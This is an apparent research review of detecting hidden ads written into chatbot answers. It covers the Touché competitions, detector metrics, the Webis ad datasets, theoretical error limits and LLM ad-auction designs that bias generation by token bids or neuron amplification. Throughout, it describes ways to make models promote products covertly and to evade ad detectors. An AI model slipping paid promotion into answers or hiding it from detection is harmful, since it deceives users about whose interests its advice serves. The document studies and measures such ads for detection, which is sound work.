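# Detecting Hidden Advertisements in Chatbot Answers: What Yes-or-No Classifiers Miss and What Readers Notice

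## Ads written into chatbot answers, and the two ways of testing whether they are hidden

Native advertising is paid promotion that takes the same form as the material around it, such as a sponsored article in a magazine's ordinary layout. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, describes it in a guide for businesses as content that "bears a similarity to" the news, reviews and entertainment surrounding it online. Newspapers and magazines carried native ads long before the web. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now write a promotion into an answer so that it reads like the rest of the text. Researchers call this a generated native ad. An organic response is an answer that a model writes without any instruction or payment to promote something. How well an ad is hidden depends on whether software or a person is looking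 for it. Researchers have mostly tested with software, and a few have asked people.

Some hypothetical examples in the FTC's guide resemble what a chatbot could do. In one, a kitchen cabinet company pays a lifestyle magazine for an article on ten kitchen must-haves, illustrated mostly with the company's products. The article needs a clear label because the FTC expects readers to take it for the writer's independent opinion. In another, a magazine runs an unpaid article on twenty beautiful places to vacation, and a resort hotel pays for a photo of its beach to appear as the twenty-first picture. This is very close to the chatbot case, because one item in a genuine article is an ad. The FTC cares about such ads because people give information a different weight when they know it is advertising. A misleading format counts as deceptive even if every claim in the ad is true.

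*Detecting Generated Native Ads in Conversational Search* (Schmidt, Zelch and colleagues, 2024) notes that ads in chatbot answers also closely resemble product placement, the paid appearance of a brand in a film or music video. The FTC does not require disclosure for some product placement, such as a video game whose characters wear a sponsor's sunglasses, because the game makes no factual claim about the sunglasses and players are unlikely to care who chose them. Someone who asks a chatbot which sunglasses to buy probably does care who chose the ones it recommends.

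### How an ad gets into the answer

Many chatbots and AI search engines use retrieval-augmented generation. The system searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the user's query, then passes them with the query to a language model, which writes a single answer from them. A traditional results page at least nominally keeps paid links apart from the others, whereas a generated answer is one continuous text. An ad inside that text is the harder case, but a company can also keep its ads outside it. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI for a design that leaves the answer unchanged and adds the ad as a separate component.

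Kim, Coelho and colleagues (2025), in *TeamCMU at Touché*, built a two-stage system for that case. One model reads the retrieved passages and writes an ordinary answer. Then an "ad-rewriter" receives the query, the answer and a product, and returns the answer with the product worked in. Schmidt and colleagues had earlier imagined how such a service could work as a business. The advertiser picks the queries, names the product and lists the qualities to stress, and the search provider's model writes the text. This saves the advertiser from writing prompts and the provider from running prompts written by outsiders.

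Heineking, Zelch and colleagues (2025), in *Advertisement in Retrieval-Augmented Generation 2025*, give a short example. Their slides present a competition, part of a research series named Touché, in which teams wrote ads into answers and built programs to detect them. The query is "spider man remastered", a video game. The product is the PlayStation 5, and the qualities to stress are its 4K graphics and its being innovative. Both versions of the answer open by asking whether the reader wants information about the game, and then they part:

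- Organic response: "It is an action-packed game ..."
- Response with the ad: "With the PlayStation 5, you can experience Peter Parker's adventure in breathtaking 4K resolution ..."

The sentence with the ad is still about the game, but it gets there by way of a console that the user never mentioned.

Some insertions are less smooth. Touché's *Advertisement in Retrieval-Augmented Generation 2026*, the task page for the following year, shows an answer to someone who wants a budget-friendly cold brew coffee maker. The organic part recommends machines from OXO, County Line Kitchen and Braun. Three more sentences then promote a tea bottle from Bird & Blend Tea Co. The answer praises all four brands, but only the tea bottle counts as an ad, so a program that looked only for brand names or praise could not tell it from the organic recommendations. The accompanying data record labels the whole response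 1, for "ad", and lists the advertiser, the item and the exact character positions of the inserted text.

In both examples, somebody inserted an ad into a finished answer. Other schemes would involve no separate insertion. In *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) describe proposals in which advertisers bid to shift the probabilities a model uses to pick each next word, so a commercial slant could run through the entire answer. They note that their own tests cover only ads that a model inserted afterwards.

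### What an ad detector does

Ordinary ad blockers don't help with ads written into chatbot answers. Schmidt and colleagues explain that these blockers stop a web page from loading advertising scripts or sending requests to ad servers. An ad inside an answer arrives as plain text with the rest of the answer, so it can only be detected from the wording.

An ad detector is a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort texts into classes. It gives each response a score, usually a number between 0 and 1 that stands for the probability of an ad. It then labels the response "ad" if the score reaches a threshold its builders have chosen, and "no ad" if it falls short. The classifier that Kim and colleagues trained scores the query and the whole response together. Some of the classifiers in the 2026 study by Heineking and colleagues score one sentence at a time and label the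 response "ad" if any sentence reaches the threshold. Either way, the binary label doesn't show how far the score was from the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a response at 0.51 and a response at 0.99 are both labelled "ad".

The usual measures of a detector are all calculated from one table of counts. The table below gives these counts for MiniLM, a small text model that Heineking and colleagues trained to spot ads and then ran on 6,220 responses. They report how many responses with ads it detected and how many it missed. The number of false alarms can be calculated to within about one response from the precision and F1 they report.

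| | Detector flags it | Detector does not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response contains an ad | 1,785 | 119 | 1,904 |
| Response contains no ad | about 43 | about 4,273 | 4,316 |

Recall is the share of responses with ads that the detector flags: 1,785 / 1,904 = 0.9375. The false negative rate is the share it misses, 119 / 1,904 = 0.0625, and the two always add up to 1. Precision looks down the first column instead of along the first row. It is the share of flagged responses that really contain an ad, here 1,785 / 1,828, or 0.976. F1 combines precision and recall in their harmonic mean:

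F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.957

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two, so a detector needs both to be high to get a high F1. Suppose a detector flagged every response in the 2025 Touché detection test, where 2,055 responses had ads and 4,693 did not. Its recall would be 1 and its precision 0.305. The plain average of the two would be 0.65, but F1 would be 0.467.

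A weakness of precision is that, unlike recall, it depends on how common ads are. Nearly a third of the responses in the MiniLM table contain an ad. If only one in a hundred did, and the detector's error rates stayed the same, it would catch about 94 of the 100 ads in 10,000 responses and raise about 99 false alarms. Precision would drop from 0.976 to just under 0.5.

The share of ads that a detector misses can therefore serve as a measure of how well the ads are hidden. In 2025, the Touché organisers ran one fixed detector over the 367 responses that each submission had generated, and ranked the submissions by an evasion score equal to 1 minus recall. This score is the detector's false negative rate, but here a higher value is better because the submissions are trying to hide the ads.

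An evasion score belongs to a set of ads and a detector together, and the threshold is part of the detector. The slides by Heineking and colleagues happen to show how much this matters. They include a naive Bayes classifier, a simple program that works from word statistics, at three different thresholds on the same detection test. At 0.10 its recall was 0.968, at 0.25 it was 0.638, and at 0.40 it was 0.257. The share of missed ads thus went from 3% to 74% without a change to a single word of any ad. Precision rose over the same range, but only from 0.307 to 0.367. (The slides credit this baseline with "decent effectiveness", which seems generous. Its best F1 is 0.467, the same as for flagging everything.)

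### Asking readers instead

The other way to find out whether an ad is hidden is to show it to people. Zelch, Hagen and Potthast (2024), in *A User Study on the Acceptance of Native Advertising in Generative IR*, recruited participants through the online platform Prolific and had them read answers with ads in them. At first the questions did not mention advertising. Participants rated how informative and how coherent each text was, and could add comments. The researchers then disclosed the ads and asked participants to rate the texts again and list everything each one advertised. The comments made before the disclosure are evidence of what people notice when they are not looking for ads, and the later lists show how much they can find once they know to look.

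Readers can also notice a brand without recognising an ad. Brand noticing is awareness that the text mentioned a product or company, while ad recognition is the judgement that the mention was paid for or meant to promote. One participant in the study by Zelch and colleagues recognised an ad, writing that "the final line about Samsung feels like it is an advertisement". Another, apparently after the disclosure, wrote "I wondered why they had talked about Facebook!" That person had noticed the brand but, it seems, had not concluded that it was an ad. In *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), participants who conversed with a chatbot that promoted products generally noticed the products but did not necessarily think of them as ads. Asking readers only "did you see a brand?" could therefore produce very different figures from asking "was this an ad?" about the same text.

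Reader tests are rarer than detector tests because each one needs several willing participants per text, and participants stop being naive once a researcher mentions ads. A detector can score thousands of responses and rescore them after every change to the wording. Language models can't simply replace the readers. When Ai and colleagues had eight leading models judge the placement of ads in place of people, even the most consistent model reversed about a quarter of its decisions when the two options swapped places.

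### Two doubts about detector scores

Kim and colleagues use detectors throughout their paper, but under limitations they give two reasons to be wary of relying on them. One is that a binary classifier may "fall short in fully capturing nuanced or context-dependent advertisements". The PlayStation sentence shows how context could matter. It is a plug for a console when the query is about the game, but nearly the same sentence would be an answer, though an overly enthusiastic one, if someone asked what the game looks like on a PlayStation 5.

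They also doubt their measure of detectability, because it relies on classifiers and "what evades a model may still be obvious to a human reader". Schmidt and colleagues found that their detectors had partly learned stock openings such as "for those who", which the ad-writing model used when a product did not fit the text. An advertiser could evade the software by dropping those phrases, but a person who had asked about coffee makers would still wonder why the answer mentioned a tea bottle.

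A detector's evasion score could mislead in two ways. If yes-or-no labels leave out the subtler kinds of promotion, a low score offers little reassurance, because the promotion that matters may never have been counted. If readers notice ads that detectors miss, a high score exaggerates how well the ads are hidden. Both problems could occur at once, with different ads.

Kim and colleagues present both doubts as suspicions, which are reasonable, but do not test them. Their experiments set ad-rewriters against classifiers and judge every ad by a yes-or-no decision, so there is no finer label to compare it with. No readers judged whether the ads stood out. The Touché organisers examined up to 100 responses from each submission by hand, but they report only on whether the answers were valid and relevant and whether the qualities belonged to the right product.

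It also leaves out the reverse case, an ad that a detector catches but readers miss. This case deserves at least as much attention, because people struggled to identify ads in generated answers in a study cited in *Overview of Touché 2025* (Kiesel, Çöltekin and colleagues, 2025).

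## What a yes-or-no label can and cannot express

Kim and colleagues worry about "nuanced or context-dependent" ads, which a detector could miss for at least three reasons. The yes-or-no label may be too coarse, because it gives one verdict on a whole response. The detector may lack information it needs, such as the query, the earlier conversation or a record of who paid. Or its training examples may be too narrow for it to have learned what this kind of ad looks like. A missed ad is therefore not necessarily the fault of the yes-or-no label, and each of these problems needs a different remedy.

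### Coarse output, poor input and narrow training

The label "ad" is correct for Touché's cold brew answer, but it doesn't show which of the four brands the ad is for, and it would be the same whether the tea bottle took up one clause or the entire answer. A finer label could fix this by marking the promotional words or rating how strong the promotion is. *NaiAD* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection of 58,999 answers containing ads, with labels of roughly this kind. Each answer is rated from 1 to 5 on four scales: relevance to the query, coherence, how effectively it advertises and how likely a reader is to click. People rated 684 of the answers. A language model rated the rest, and the researchers used the human ratings to correct its biases. The scales measure how good an ad is for the user and the advertiser, not how well it is hidden, but the collection shows that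 researchers can produce finer labels in bulk.

Even with finer labels, a detector that reads only the response can't tell whether the PlayStation sentence from the previous section is a plug or close to an answer. Some researchers deliberately accept this restriction. *JU-NLP at Touché* (2025), by another team in the same competition, describes detectors for "real-world scenarios where only the response text is available". For the PlayStation sentence, the remedy is to add the query, which the detector of Kim and colleagues already receives.

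Kim and colleagues also had a problem with narrow training data. Their first detector learned from a single public collection and reached about 98% accuracy on unseen answers from that collection, but it failed on ads with more natural or implicit wording. They then had a language model write indirect promotions of real products, along with hard negatives, which are factual descriptions of products with no promotional intent. Detectors trained on both the collection and this new material handled varied ads better, though they still gave a yes-or-no decision about a query and a response. So the failure that Kim and colleagues observed seems to have come mostly from the training examples, even though the limitation they state is about binary classifiers.

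Showing a missed ad to a careful reader can give a rough idea of why the detector missed it. If the reader spots the ad from the response alone, the detector probably needed better training. If they spot it only after seeing the query or the earlier conversation, the detector needed that context as input. If they call the response "slightly promotional" and resist choosing between yes and no, the label is too coarse. And if they can't tell even after reading the whole conversation, only a record of payment can show whether the response contains an ad.

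### Payment is not a property of the text

An organic response and a generated native ad can consist of exactly the same words. The second is an ad because of how it was produced: someone paid for it or instructed the model to promote something.

Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot for a cold brew coffee maker, and all of them get the same answer, word for word, recommending one machine. The manufacturer paid for 30 of these answers, perhaps because its campaign ran in only some regions. The chatbot gave the other 70 without payment. A detector that reads only the text must give all 100 answers the same label, because they are identical.

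| | Paid answers flagged | Unpaid answers flagged | Recall | Precision | Share of labels that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag all | 30 of 30 | 70 of 70 | 1 | 0.30 | 30% |
| Flag none | 0 of 30 | 0 of 70 | 0 | undefined | 70% |

Neither better training nor a larger model can help here. Flagging answers by coin toss doesn't help either, because it would catch about half of the paid ones but its precision would still be about 0.30.

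Real chatbots rarely repeat themselves word for word, so the example is extreme. But ordinary answers contain much of the language that might seem to reveal an ad. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, put 117 real shopping questions to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Google's AI Overviews, three times each. When ChatGPT recommended a product, it expressed a preference in the first person ("my pick") in 79% of answers and called some product the best in 73%. Gemini used the first person in only 7%, and AI Overviews in 2%. The researchers did not check whether anyone had paid for these recommendations, so we can't assume they were all organic. But if enthusiasm appears in most of a chatbot's product advice, it is weak evidence of payment. A detector trained on Gemini's less personal answers might also raise many false alarms on ChatGPT's.

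### The smallest possible error

When paid and unpaid texts are neither identical nor completely different, the total variation distance (TV) between them limits how well any detector can do. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) defines TV as the largest difference between the probabilities that two sources of text give to the same event. Here, TV measures how much more often paid answers fall within a set of texts than unpaid answers do, with the set chosen to make that gap as large as possible. TV is 0 if the two kinds of answer are equally likely to have any given wording, and 1 if they never share a wording.

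A yes-or-no detector amounts to a choice of which texts to flag. Its recall is the probability that a paid text falls in the flagged set, and its false alarm rate is the probability that an unpaid text does. The difference between these two can't exceed the TV, because the TV is the largest such difference there is. Therefore the share of ads missed and the share of unpaid answers wrongly flagged must add up to at least 1 − TV. *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025) gives this result under its usual name, Le Cam's lemma. If paid and unpaid answers are equally common, the overall error rate is the average of the two shares, so

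minimum error = (1 − TV) / 2

For example, suppose an unpaid chatbot recommends brand A in 20% of its answers about laptops, and payment raises this to 60% but changes nothing else. The total variation (TV) distance between the paid and unpaid answers is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, and the smallest possible error is 0.3. A detector achieves this error by flagging every recommendation of brand A. It misses 40% of the paid answers and wrongly flags 20% of the unpaid ones, which averages to 30%.

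More generally, the best detector compares how probable a text is with payment and without it, and flags the text if payment makes it more probable. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) proves that a detector based on this ratio reaches the limit. In practice nobody outside the company knows these probabilities, so real detectors do worse. (All three papers are about telling AI output from human or real material, but the lemma holds for any two sources.)

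The limit appears to matter little for the ads that researchers have tested so far. A detector's recall minus its false alarm rate is a lower bound on the TV. For MiniLM in the previous section, this is 0.9375 − 0.01, or roughly 0.93. The ads in that test therefore differed enough from the organic responses that the smallest possible error was under 4%. If detectors miss ads like those, the cause is a weakness in the detectors. The limit becomes an obstacle only when paid answers closely resemble the unpaid answers that a chatbot would have given.

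It also applies to one answer at a time. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* shows that collecting more samples pushes the TV towards 1 exponentially fast, provided that the two sources differ at all. In the laptop example, suppose the company either pays for every answer or for none, and someone collects 25 independent answers. Brand A should turn up in about 15 of them with payment and about 5 without. Concluding that there was payment whenever it turns up in 10 or more would be wrong less than 2% of the time in either case. An investigator would need to know the unpaid rate first, and ordinary variation makes that harder to establish. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues repeated a question to ChatGPT, two answers had on average only about 18% of their recommended products in common. (The true overlap is somewhat higher, because the count treated different names for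 the same product as different products.)

### Auctions that leave no separate ad sentence

Whether paid answers will come to resemble unpaid ones depends partly on what advertisers can buy. *LERA* (2026), a proposal for ad auctions in chatbots, sorts existing designs by whether the auction happens before or after the model generates text. For detection, it matters more whether the advertiser buys a part of the answer that can be separated from the rest.

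*Ad Auctions for LLMs via Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Hajiaghayi, Lahaie and colleagues, 2024) describes an auction in which advertisers buy a segment of the output, which may be a sentence, a paragraph or the whole output. The system retrieves candidate ads for the query, and each ad's chance of winning is proportional to its bid multiplied by its relevance. An ad with a bid of $2 and a relevance of 0.3 is as likely to win as one with a bid of $1 and a relevance of 0.6. The model then writes the segment with the winning ad in its prompt, mentioning the product and including a hyperlink. If the segment is a sentence or a paragraph, the platform knows where the ad is, and a detector has a definite passage to find.

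In *Auctions with LLM Summaries*, Dubey, Feng and colleagues (2024) let advertisers bid for prominence. A higher bid could, for example, buy more words. The whole text is a summary of ads, with no organic text to hide them in, so the label "ad" is correct for every output but doesn't show how much of the text each advertiser bought. The boundaries between advertisers may also be loose.

Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models*, move the auction down to single tokens, the words or parts of words from which a model builds its text. A language model writes by repeatedly assigning a probability to every possible next token and drawing one. In their design each advertiser has its own model, and the auction mixes the models' probabilities in proportion to the bids. With bids b₁ and b₂ and preferred probabilities p₁ and p₂, the simplest rule is

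q = (b₁p₁ + b₂p₂) / (b₁ + b₂)

Suppose Alpha Airlines bids 3 and Beta Resort bids 1. Alpha's model gives the word "Alpha" a probability of 0.8 as the next word, and Beta's gives it 0.2. The mixture gives it (3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2) / 4 = 0.65. The system draws a word, adds it to the text and repeats.

Dütting and colleagues tested this on those two invented companies. With all the weight on the airline, the model wrote "Alpha Airlines: Your ticket to paradise." As the weight moved towards the resort, the text promoted both companies and then only the resort. The blending sometimes went wrong with two competing hotels. When Gamma Hotel and Beta Resort had nearly equal weights, the model mixed up their names and wrote "Gamma Resort" and "Beta Hotel".

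Their payment rule shows why a reader can't tell from the text alone whether an advertiser paid. For a given random draw, a low bid produces one word and a bid above some threshold may produce another. The advertiser pays nothing if the word that appears is the one a bid of zero would have produced, and pays the threshold otherwise. The charge therefore depends on which word would have appeared without the bid, and the text doesn't show that.

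However, Dütting and colleagues mainly have in mind a space that a website or chatbot sets aside for commercial content. Everything in that space is advertising, and a sign above it would be enough. The harder case comes from Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024), in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*, because their auction includes a reference model that tries to be useful to the user. The system first generates a number of complete candidate replies. Each advertiser reports how much it values each one. The system then draws one reply at random, with chances that approach

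chance of a reply ∝ (its probability under the reference model) × exp(total advertiser value / τ)

as the number of candidates grows. The setting τ controls how far money can pull the result away from the reference model. If τ is large, the bids matter little.

For example, suppose only two replies are possible. The reference model gives a probability of 0.9 to a reply with no brand in it and 0.1 to a reply that mentions an online music school. The school values its mention at 2 and the other reply at 0. With τ = 1, the chance of the mention rises from 10% to about 45%. With τ = 4, it rises only to about 15%. In neither case does the system add an ad sentence to a finished answer, and the reference model could have produced the reply with the mention without any bids. At τ = 1, the TV between the paid and unpaid systems is about 0.35, so a detector that sees one reply must be wrong at least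 32% of the time if the two systems are equally common.

Soumalias and colleagues also point out a problem with word-by-word bidding that would make the result hard to label. An airline might pay for every word of a sentence on cheap flights to Hawaii up to "book via", and then lose the auction for the next word, the brand name. The sentence would then promote a rival airline, even though the first airline paid for most of it.

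A newer design, described in *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (Yun, Xu and colleagues, 2026), identifies the neurons, the internal units of a model, that most strongly push it towards naming a particular brand. Advertisers pay to amplify a certain number of these neurons while the model writes. The prompt stays the same, and nobody inserts any text. Amplifying more neurons increased the brand's presence in the answers.

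An ad in these designs may have no boundaries, but it isn't necessarily invisible. In the worked example by Soumalias and colleagues, the paid reply recommends "Platforms like MusicMastery", while their ordinary reference model suggested finding a good teacher. They note that advertisers value explicit mentions and that the reference model very rarely produces them. For a little-known brand, then, the name itself could reveal the ad. The name would be weaker evidence for a famous brand that an unpaid model already recommends often. This is still theory, since Heineking and colleagues left tests of biased generation for future work.

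### Four hard cases for the label

**A paid product among fair alternatives.** A user asks for headphones, and the answer describes five models accurately, but one manufacturer paid to be included. Heineking and colleagues count such a mention as a covert ad, and the label "ad" is correct by the payment test. But if an unpaid answer would often have included the same model, the text is poor evidence of whether anyone paid. The label also does not show which of the five models is the ad. Marking the paid model would fix this problem with the output, but the input would still be poor evidence of payment.

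A company might pay to have a rival left out of an answer. The answer would then have no promotional passage to mark, and if an ad is a promotion written into the answer, it arguably contains no ad. "No ad" could be formally correct while the user misses the best product. A detector might catch the omission only if it could compare the answer with something else, such as the passages that the system retrieved. A user can also ask the chatbot for a comparison. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested a short request for a neutral comparison table on twelve language models. The request cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 among the open-source models and to zero on each OpenAI model. Those tests concern products that a model promotes, so they are only indirect evidence about products it leaves out. The method also depends on the user knowing to ask.

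A detector that labels each answer separately cannot represent a sales pitch spread across several answers. For example, a user asks a chatbot about back pain, and it explains that mattress firmness matters. Two questions later it mentions that one type of foam stays firm longest, and when the user asks what to buy, it names the company that makes this foam. Each answer could pass as ordinary advice, and the last one responds to a direct request. To detect the pitch, the detector would need the whole conversation as input, examples of such conversations to learn from, and a label that applies to the conversation.

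A sponsored recommendation can still be useful, since the best bicycle light for a dark commute may be the one whose maker paid. The user has good reason to want the recommendation and also to know about the payment, because people weigh advertising differently from independent advice. A single yes-or-no label can record whether someone paid or whether the answer served the user badly, but not both. Separate ratings like those of Zhang and colleagues are most useful in such cases. Zhang and colleagues deliberately produced answers that scored well on one scale and badly on another, because language models otherwise tended to write answers that were good or bad on every scale.

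### What supporters of the label can reply

A detector's score is already graded, which answers part of the complaint. In the example with 100 identical answers, a score of 0.30 for each would be accurate and more informative than either label. But the score expresses how likely an answer is to contain an ad, not how strong or well hidden the ad is. A blatant sales pitch and a discreet mention can both score 0.99 if the detector has learned to recognise both.

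Using a graded score instead of a yes-or-no label doesn't remove the limit on single texts either. Researchers often judge scores by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random ad scores higher than a random organic response. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) shows that this area can be at most 1/2 + TV − TV²/2. That maximum is 0.82 for the laptop example and 0.5, no better than chance, for identical texts.

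Developers can also add context to the input. More information never makes the best possible detector worse, because it could ignore the extra part. Software on the user's own device could read the query and the whole conversation, but it would normally have no access to payment records. If the platform published those records, the software could simply read them instead of trying to detect ads. With word-level bidding, it isn't obvious what the record should contain. A list of charges per word would be complete but of little use to someone shopping for headphones. A statement of how the answer would have differed without the bids would be more helpful, though one changed word can alter everything that follows it.

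An ad blocker needs yes-or-no decisions because it must either remove something or leave it alone, and a threshold on the score is a reasonable way to choose. The case for giving one label to a whole answer is weaker, because a blocker that acted on that label would have to delete the organic advice along with the ad. Heineking and colleagues likewise note that a blocker needs the exact position of an ad to avoid removing too much.

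## Tests on fixed collections of ads

Most of the evidence on ad detectors comes from two public collections of chatbot answers, the Webis Generated Native Ads datasets of 2024 and 2025. For both, researchers gathered answers from AI search engines, had language models write ads into copies of some of them, and labelled those copies "ad". Detectors trained on part of either collection have scored close to perfectly on that collection, but detectors trained on the first did much worse on the second.

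### How researchers built the collections

To build the 2024 collection, Schmidt and colleagues took up to 500 of the keyword queries that advertisers compete for most in each of ten commercial topics, such as banking, restaurants and vacation. They sent every query twice to YouChat and twice to Microsoft Copilot, and kept the English answers of four to twelve sentences. They used GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading OpenAI model, to suggest products and the qualities to praise, edited the suggestions into a list of 100 items per topic, and matched two items to each query. They then used GPT-4 Turbo to insert an item into the answer, and kept the result only if a single sentence had changed.

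The 2025 collection, which Kiesel and colleagues describe, follows the same plan, but its queries are full questions instead of keywords. Its products come from real ads that appeared when the researchers ran related searches on the search engine Startpage. Some of the ads are also longer. The cold brew answer with the tea bottle is from this collection, and its ad takes up three sentences.

| | 2024 collection | 2025 collection |
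|---|---|---|
| Queries | 4,868 keyword queries | 9,062 questions |
| Search engines | YouChat, Microsoft Copilot | Brave, Microsoft Copilot, Perplexity, You.com |
| Responses without an inserted ad | 11,303 | 35,416 |
| Responses with an inserted ad | 6,041 | 16,051 |
| Items to advertise | Lists of 100 per topic | 11,613 products and services from real ads |
| Models that wrote the ads | GPT-4 Turbo | Six models from OpenAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba |

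Published descriptions of the 2024 collection disagree. Kim and colleagues report about 7,500 queries, 7,500 responses without ads and 3,800 with them. The table uses the figures from Schmidt and colleagues, who introduced the collection. Kiesel and colleagues say GPT-4o-mini inserted the ads, but that can't be right, because OpenAI released that model two months after Schmidt and colleagues published their paper.

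### What the label records

In these collections, the researchers labeled a response "ad" if they had an ad inserted into it and "no ad" if they had not. The "ad" labels are as reliable as a record of payment. The "no ad" labels are less reliable, because a response would get that label even if a search engine had already included a paid mention in it.

Unpaid answers can also sound like advertising. AI search engines draw on company websites, and Schmidt and colleagues found that the answers sometimes copy the websites' tone. Someone who searched for "jetbluevacations" read that the service "makes it easier for travelers to book their flights and hotels". One of the researchers' detectors flagged this passage, which counts as a false alarm in the collection.

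To find out how common such cases were, three annotators labelled 50 responses that GPT-4 had wrongly flagged and 50 ads that it had missed, without knowing which were which. In 26 of the 50 false alarms, at least two annotators agreed with GPT-4 that the text was advertising. GPT-4's precision on the main test was 0.48, but it would be about 0.75 if the same proportion of all its false alarms were counted as correct.

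Schmidt and colleagues think that an ad blocker should treat these as correct detections. That makes sense for a user who wants to avoid all sales talk, but it would misinform a user who wants to know whether somebody paid for the answer.

The annotators also found 47 of the 50 ads that GPT-4 had missed. This is some direct support for the suspicion that a model can miss ads that are obvious to people. But the annotators were looking for ads, and GPT-4 was not a good detector, so the result doesn't show that ordinary readers would notice ads that the best detectors miss.

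### Near-perfect scores on the 2024 collection

Schmidt and colleagues compared two kinds of detector. The first was the sentence transformer, a small model that converts text into numbers that represent its meaning. They fine-tuned two of these, MiniLM and MPNet, by training them further on labelled pairs of neighbouring sentences. Some pairs had an ad in one of the sentences, and the others had no ad. The second kind was a general language model that received instructions but no training examples. They tried GPT-4 and two much smaller models, Mistral 7B and Alpaca 7B.

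On a test set that mixed all ten topics, MPNet had a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.97, and MiniLM had 0.99 and 0.91. GPT-4 had 0.48 and 0.77. The other two models, both smaller than GPT-4, scored no higher than 0.54 on either measure.

Later results on the same collection look similar. *Git Gud at Touché* (Kamani, Taqi and colleagues, 2025) reports an F1 of 0.995 for a fine-tuned version of DeBERTa, a larger text model. *Pirate Passau at Touché* (Al Bouhairi and Alhamzeh, 2025) reports 0.97 for a fine-tuned MiniLM, but only 0.53 for Llama 3.1 and 0.45 for Qwen 2.5, two general models given four labelled examples in their prompts. Both general models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of how a current model would do.

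The comparison also favoured the fine-tuned detectors because they had learned the collection's own labelling convention from their training examples. Under that convention, the JetBlue sentence is not an ad. This advantage has little to do with recognising advertising. GPT-4 had to rely on the ordinary meaning of "ad", and by that meaning the annotators often agreed with its answers.

Much of the 2024 collection was probably easy to classify. Al Bouhairi and Alhamzeh also tried a classifier that uses only word statistics and ignores word order, and it still reached an F1 of 0.85. Kamani and colleagues examined the errors of their best detector, which had an F1 of 0.995, and concluded that it relied on surface keywords. It had flagged a neutral list of travel sites containing phrases like "best deals" and "user-friendly". Its output was uncertain for some real ads with milder wording, such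 as one for a property manager's "secure and efficient self-guided touring technology".

The stock openings that GPT-4 Turbo used for ill-fitting products explain only a small part of this. "For those who" appeared in 399 cases and "alternatively" in 54, together at most 7.5% of the ads. Memorised product names don't explain it either, because no advertised item appears in both the training and the test data of the collection's standard split.

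Schmidt and colleagues also ran a harder test, in which they withheld one topic at a time from training and tested on it. Recall stayed at 0.89 or higher for both sentence transformers in every topic. Precision dropped more, with MiniLM's falling to 0.73 on vacation. So the detectors had learned something about these ads that carried over from one topic to another, such as from banking to gaming. But GPT-4 Turbo wrote every ad in the collection, and Schmidt and colleagues say their results are limited to its advertising style and the instructions they gave it.

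The collection also has no sentences that GPT-4 Turbo rewrote without adding an ad. Without this control, nobody can tell how far a detector has learned to recognise promotion and how far it has learned to recognise a change of writer.

### The same detectors on new ads

The Touché competition of 2025 tested this kind of detector on ads from other writers. The organisers gave the teams the 2024 collection to develop their detectors, then tested the detectors on 6,748 responses from the 2025 collection, 2,055 of which contained ads. The table shows selected results from Kiesel and colleagues, next to the F1 scores that the same kinds of detector had reached on the 2024 collection. The last row shows the organisers' own detector, which they trained on other responses from the 2025 collection.

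| Detector | F1 on 2024 ads | Precision on 2025 ads | Recall on 2025 ads | F1 on 2025 ads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JU-NLP team, DeBERTa (winner) | 0.99 to 1.00 | 0.788 | 0.758 | 0.773 |
| Kamani and colleagues, DeBERTa | 0.995 | 0.983 | 0.473 | 0.639 |
| Kim and colleagues, DeBERTa | not given | 0.945 | 0.479 | 0.636 |
| Organisers' baseline, MiniLM | 0.95 | 0.728 | 0.482 | 0.580 |
| JU-NLP team, MPNet | 0.99 | 0.977 | 0.346 | 0.511 |
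| Al Bouhairi and Alhamzeh, MiniLM | 0.97 | 0.664 | 0.294 | 0.408 |
| Organisers' detector, trained on 2025 ads | not given | 0.953 | 0.979 | 0.966 |

The drop was large for every detector with a score in both columns. Al Bouhairi and Alhamzeh's MiniLM went from 0.97 to 0.408, which is less than the 0.467 that a detector would get by flagging every response. (Their Llama 3.1 entry flagged only two of the 6,748 responses, which looks more like a technical fault than a judgement about ads.)

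Several of the detectors failed in the same way, with high precision and low recall. The one by Kamani and colleagues caught about 972 of the 2,055 ads and raised only about 17 false alarms on the 4,693 other responses. The new collection contained many ads unlike those it had learned to recognize. A lower threshold might have caught more of them, but the published scores are for only one threshold per detector, so they can't be used to check this.

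The winning detector caught far more ads, about 1,558, but raised about 419 false alarms. When nearly a third of the responses contain ads, the additional catches raise F1 more than the false alarms lower it. If only one response in a hundred contained an ad, the winner would catch about 76 of the 100 ads in 10,000 responses and raise about 880 false alarms, so 8% of its warnings would be right. The detector by Kamani and colleagues would catch 47 ads and raise about 36 false alarms, so 57% of its warnings would be right. Many users would probably prefer this detector, although it came second in the competition.

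The organisers' detector missed only about 44 ads in the same test, while the winner missed about 497. Both gave each response a single yes-or-no label, so the binary format can't be why the competing detectors missed so many of these ads. Missing context doesn't seem to be the reason either, because the organisers say they followed the training set-up of Schmidt and colleagues, which uses pairs of neighbouring sentences and leaves out the query. The most likely cause is therefore the training examples.

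The comparison is imperfect because the organisers also used a different base model, ModernBERT. This probably matters little, since the older base models also scored about 0.99 when trained and tested on ads from the same collection.

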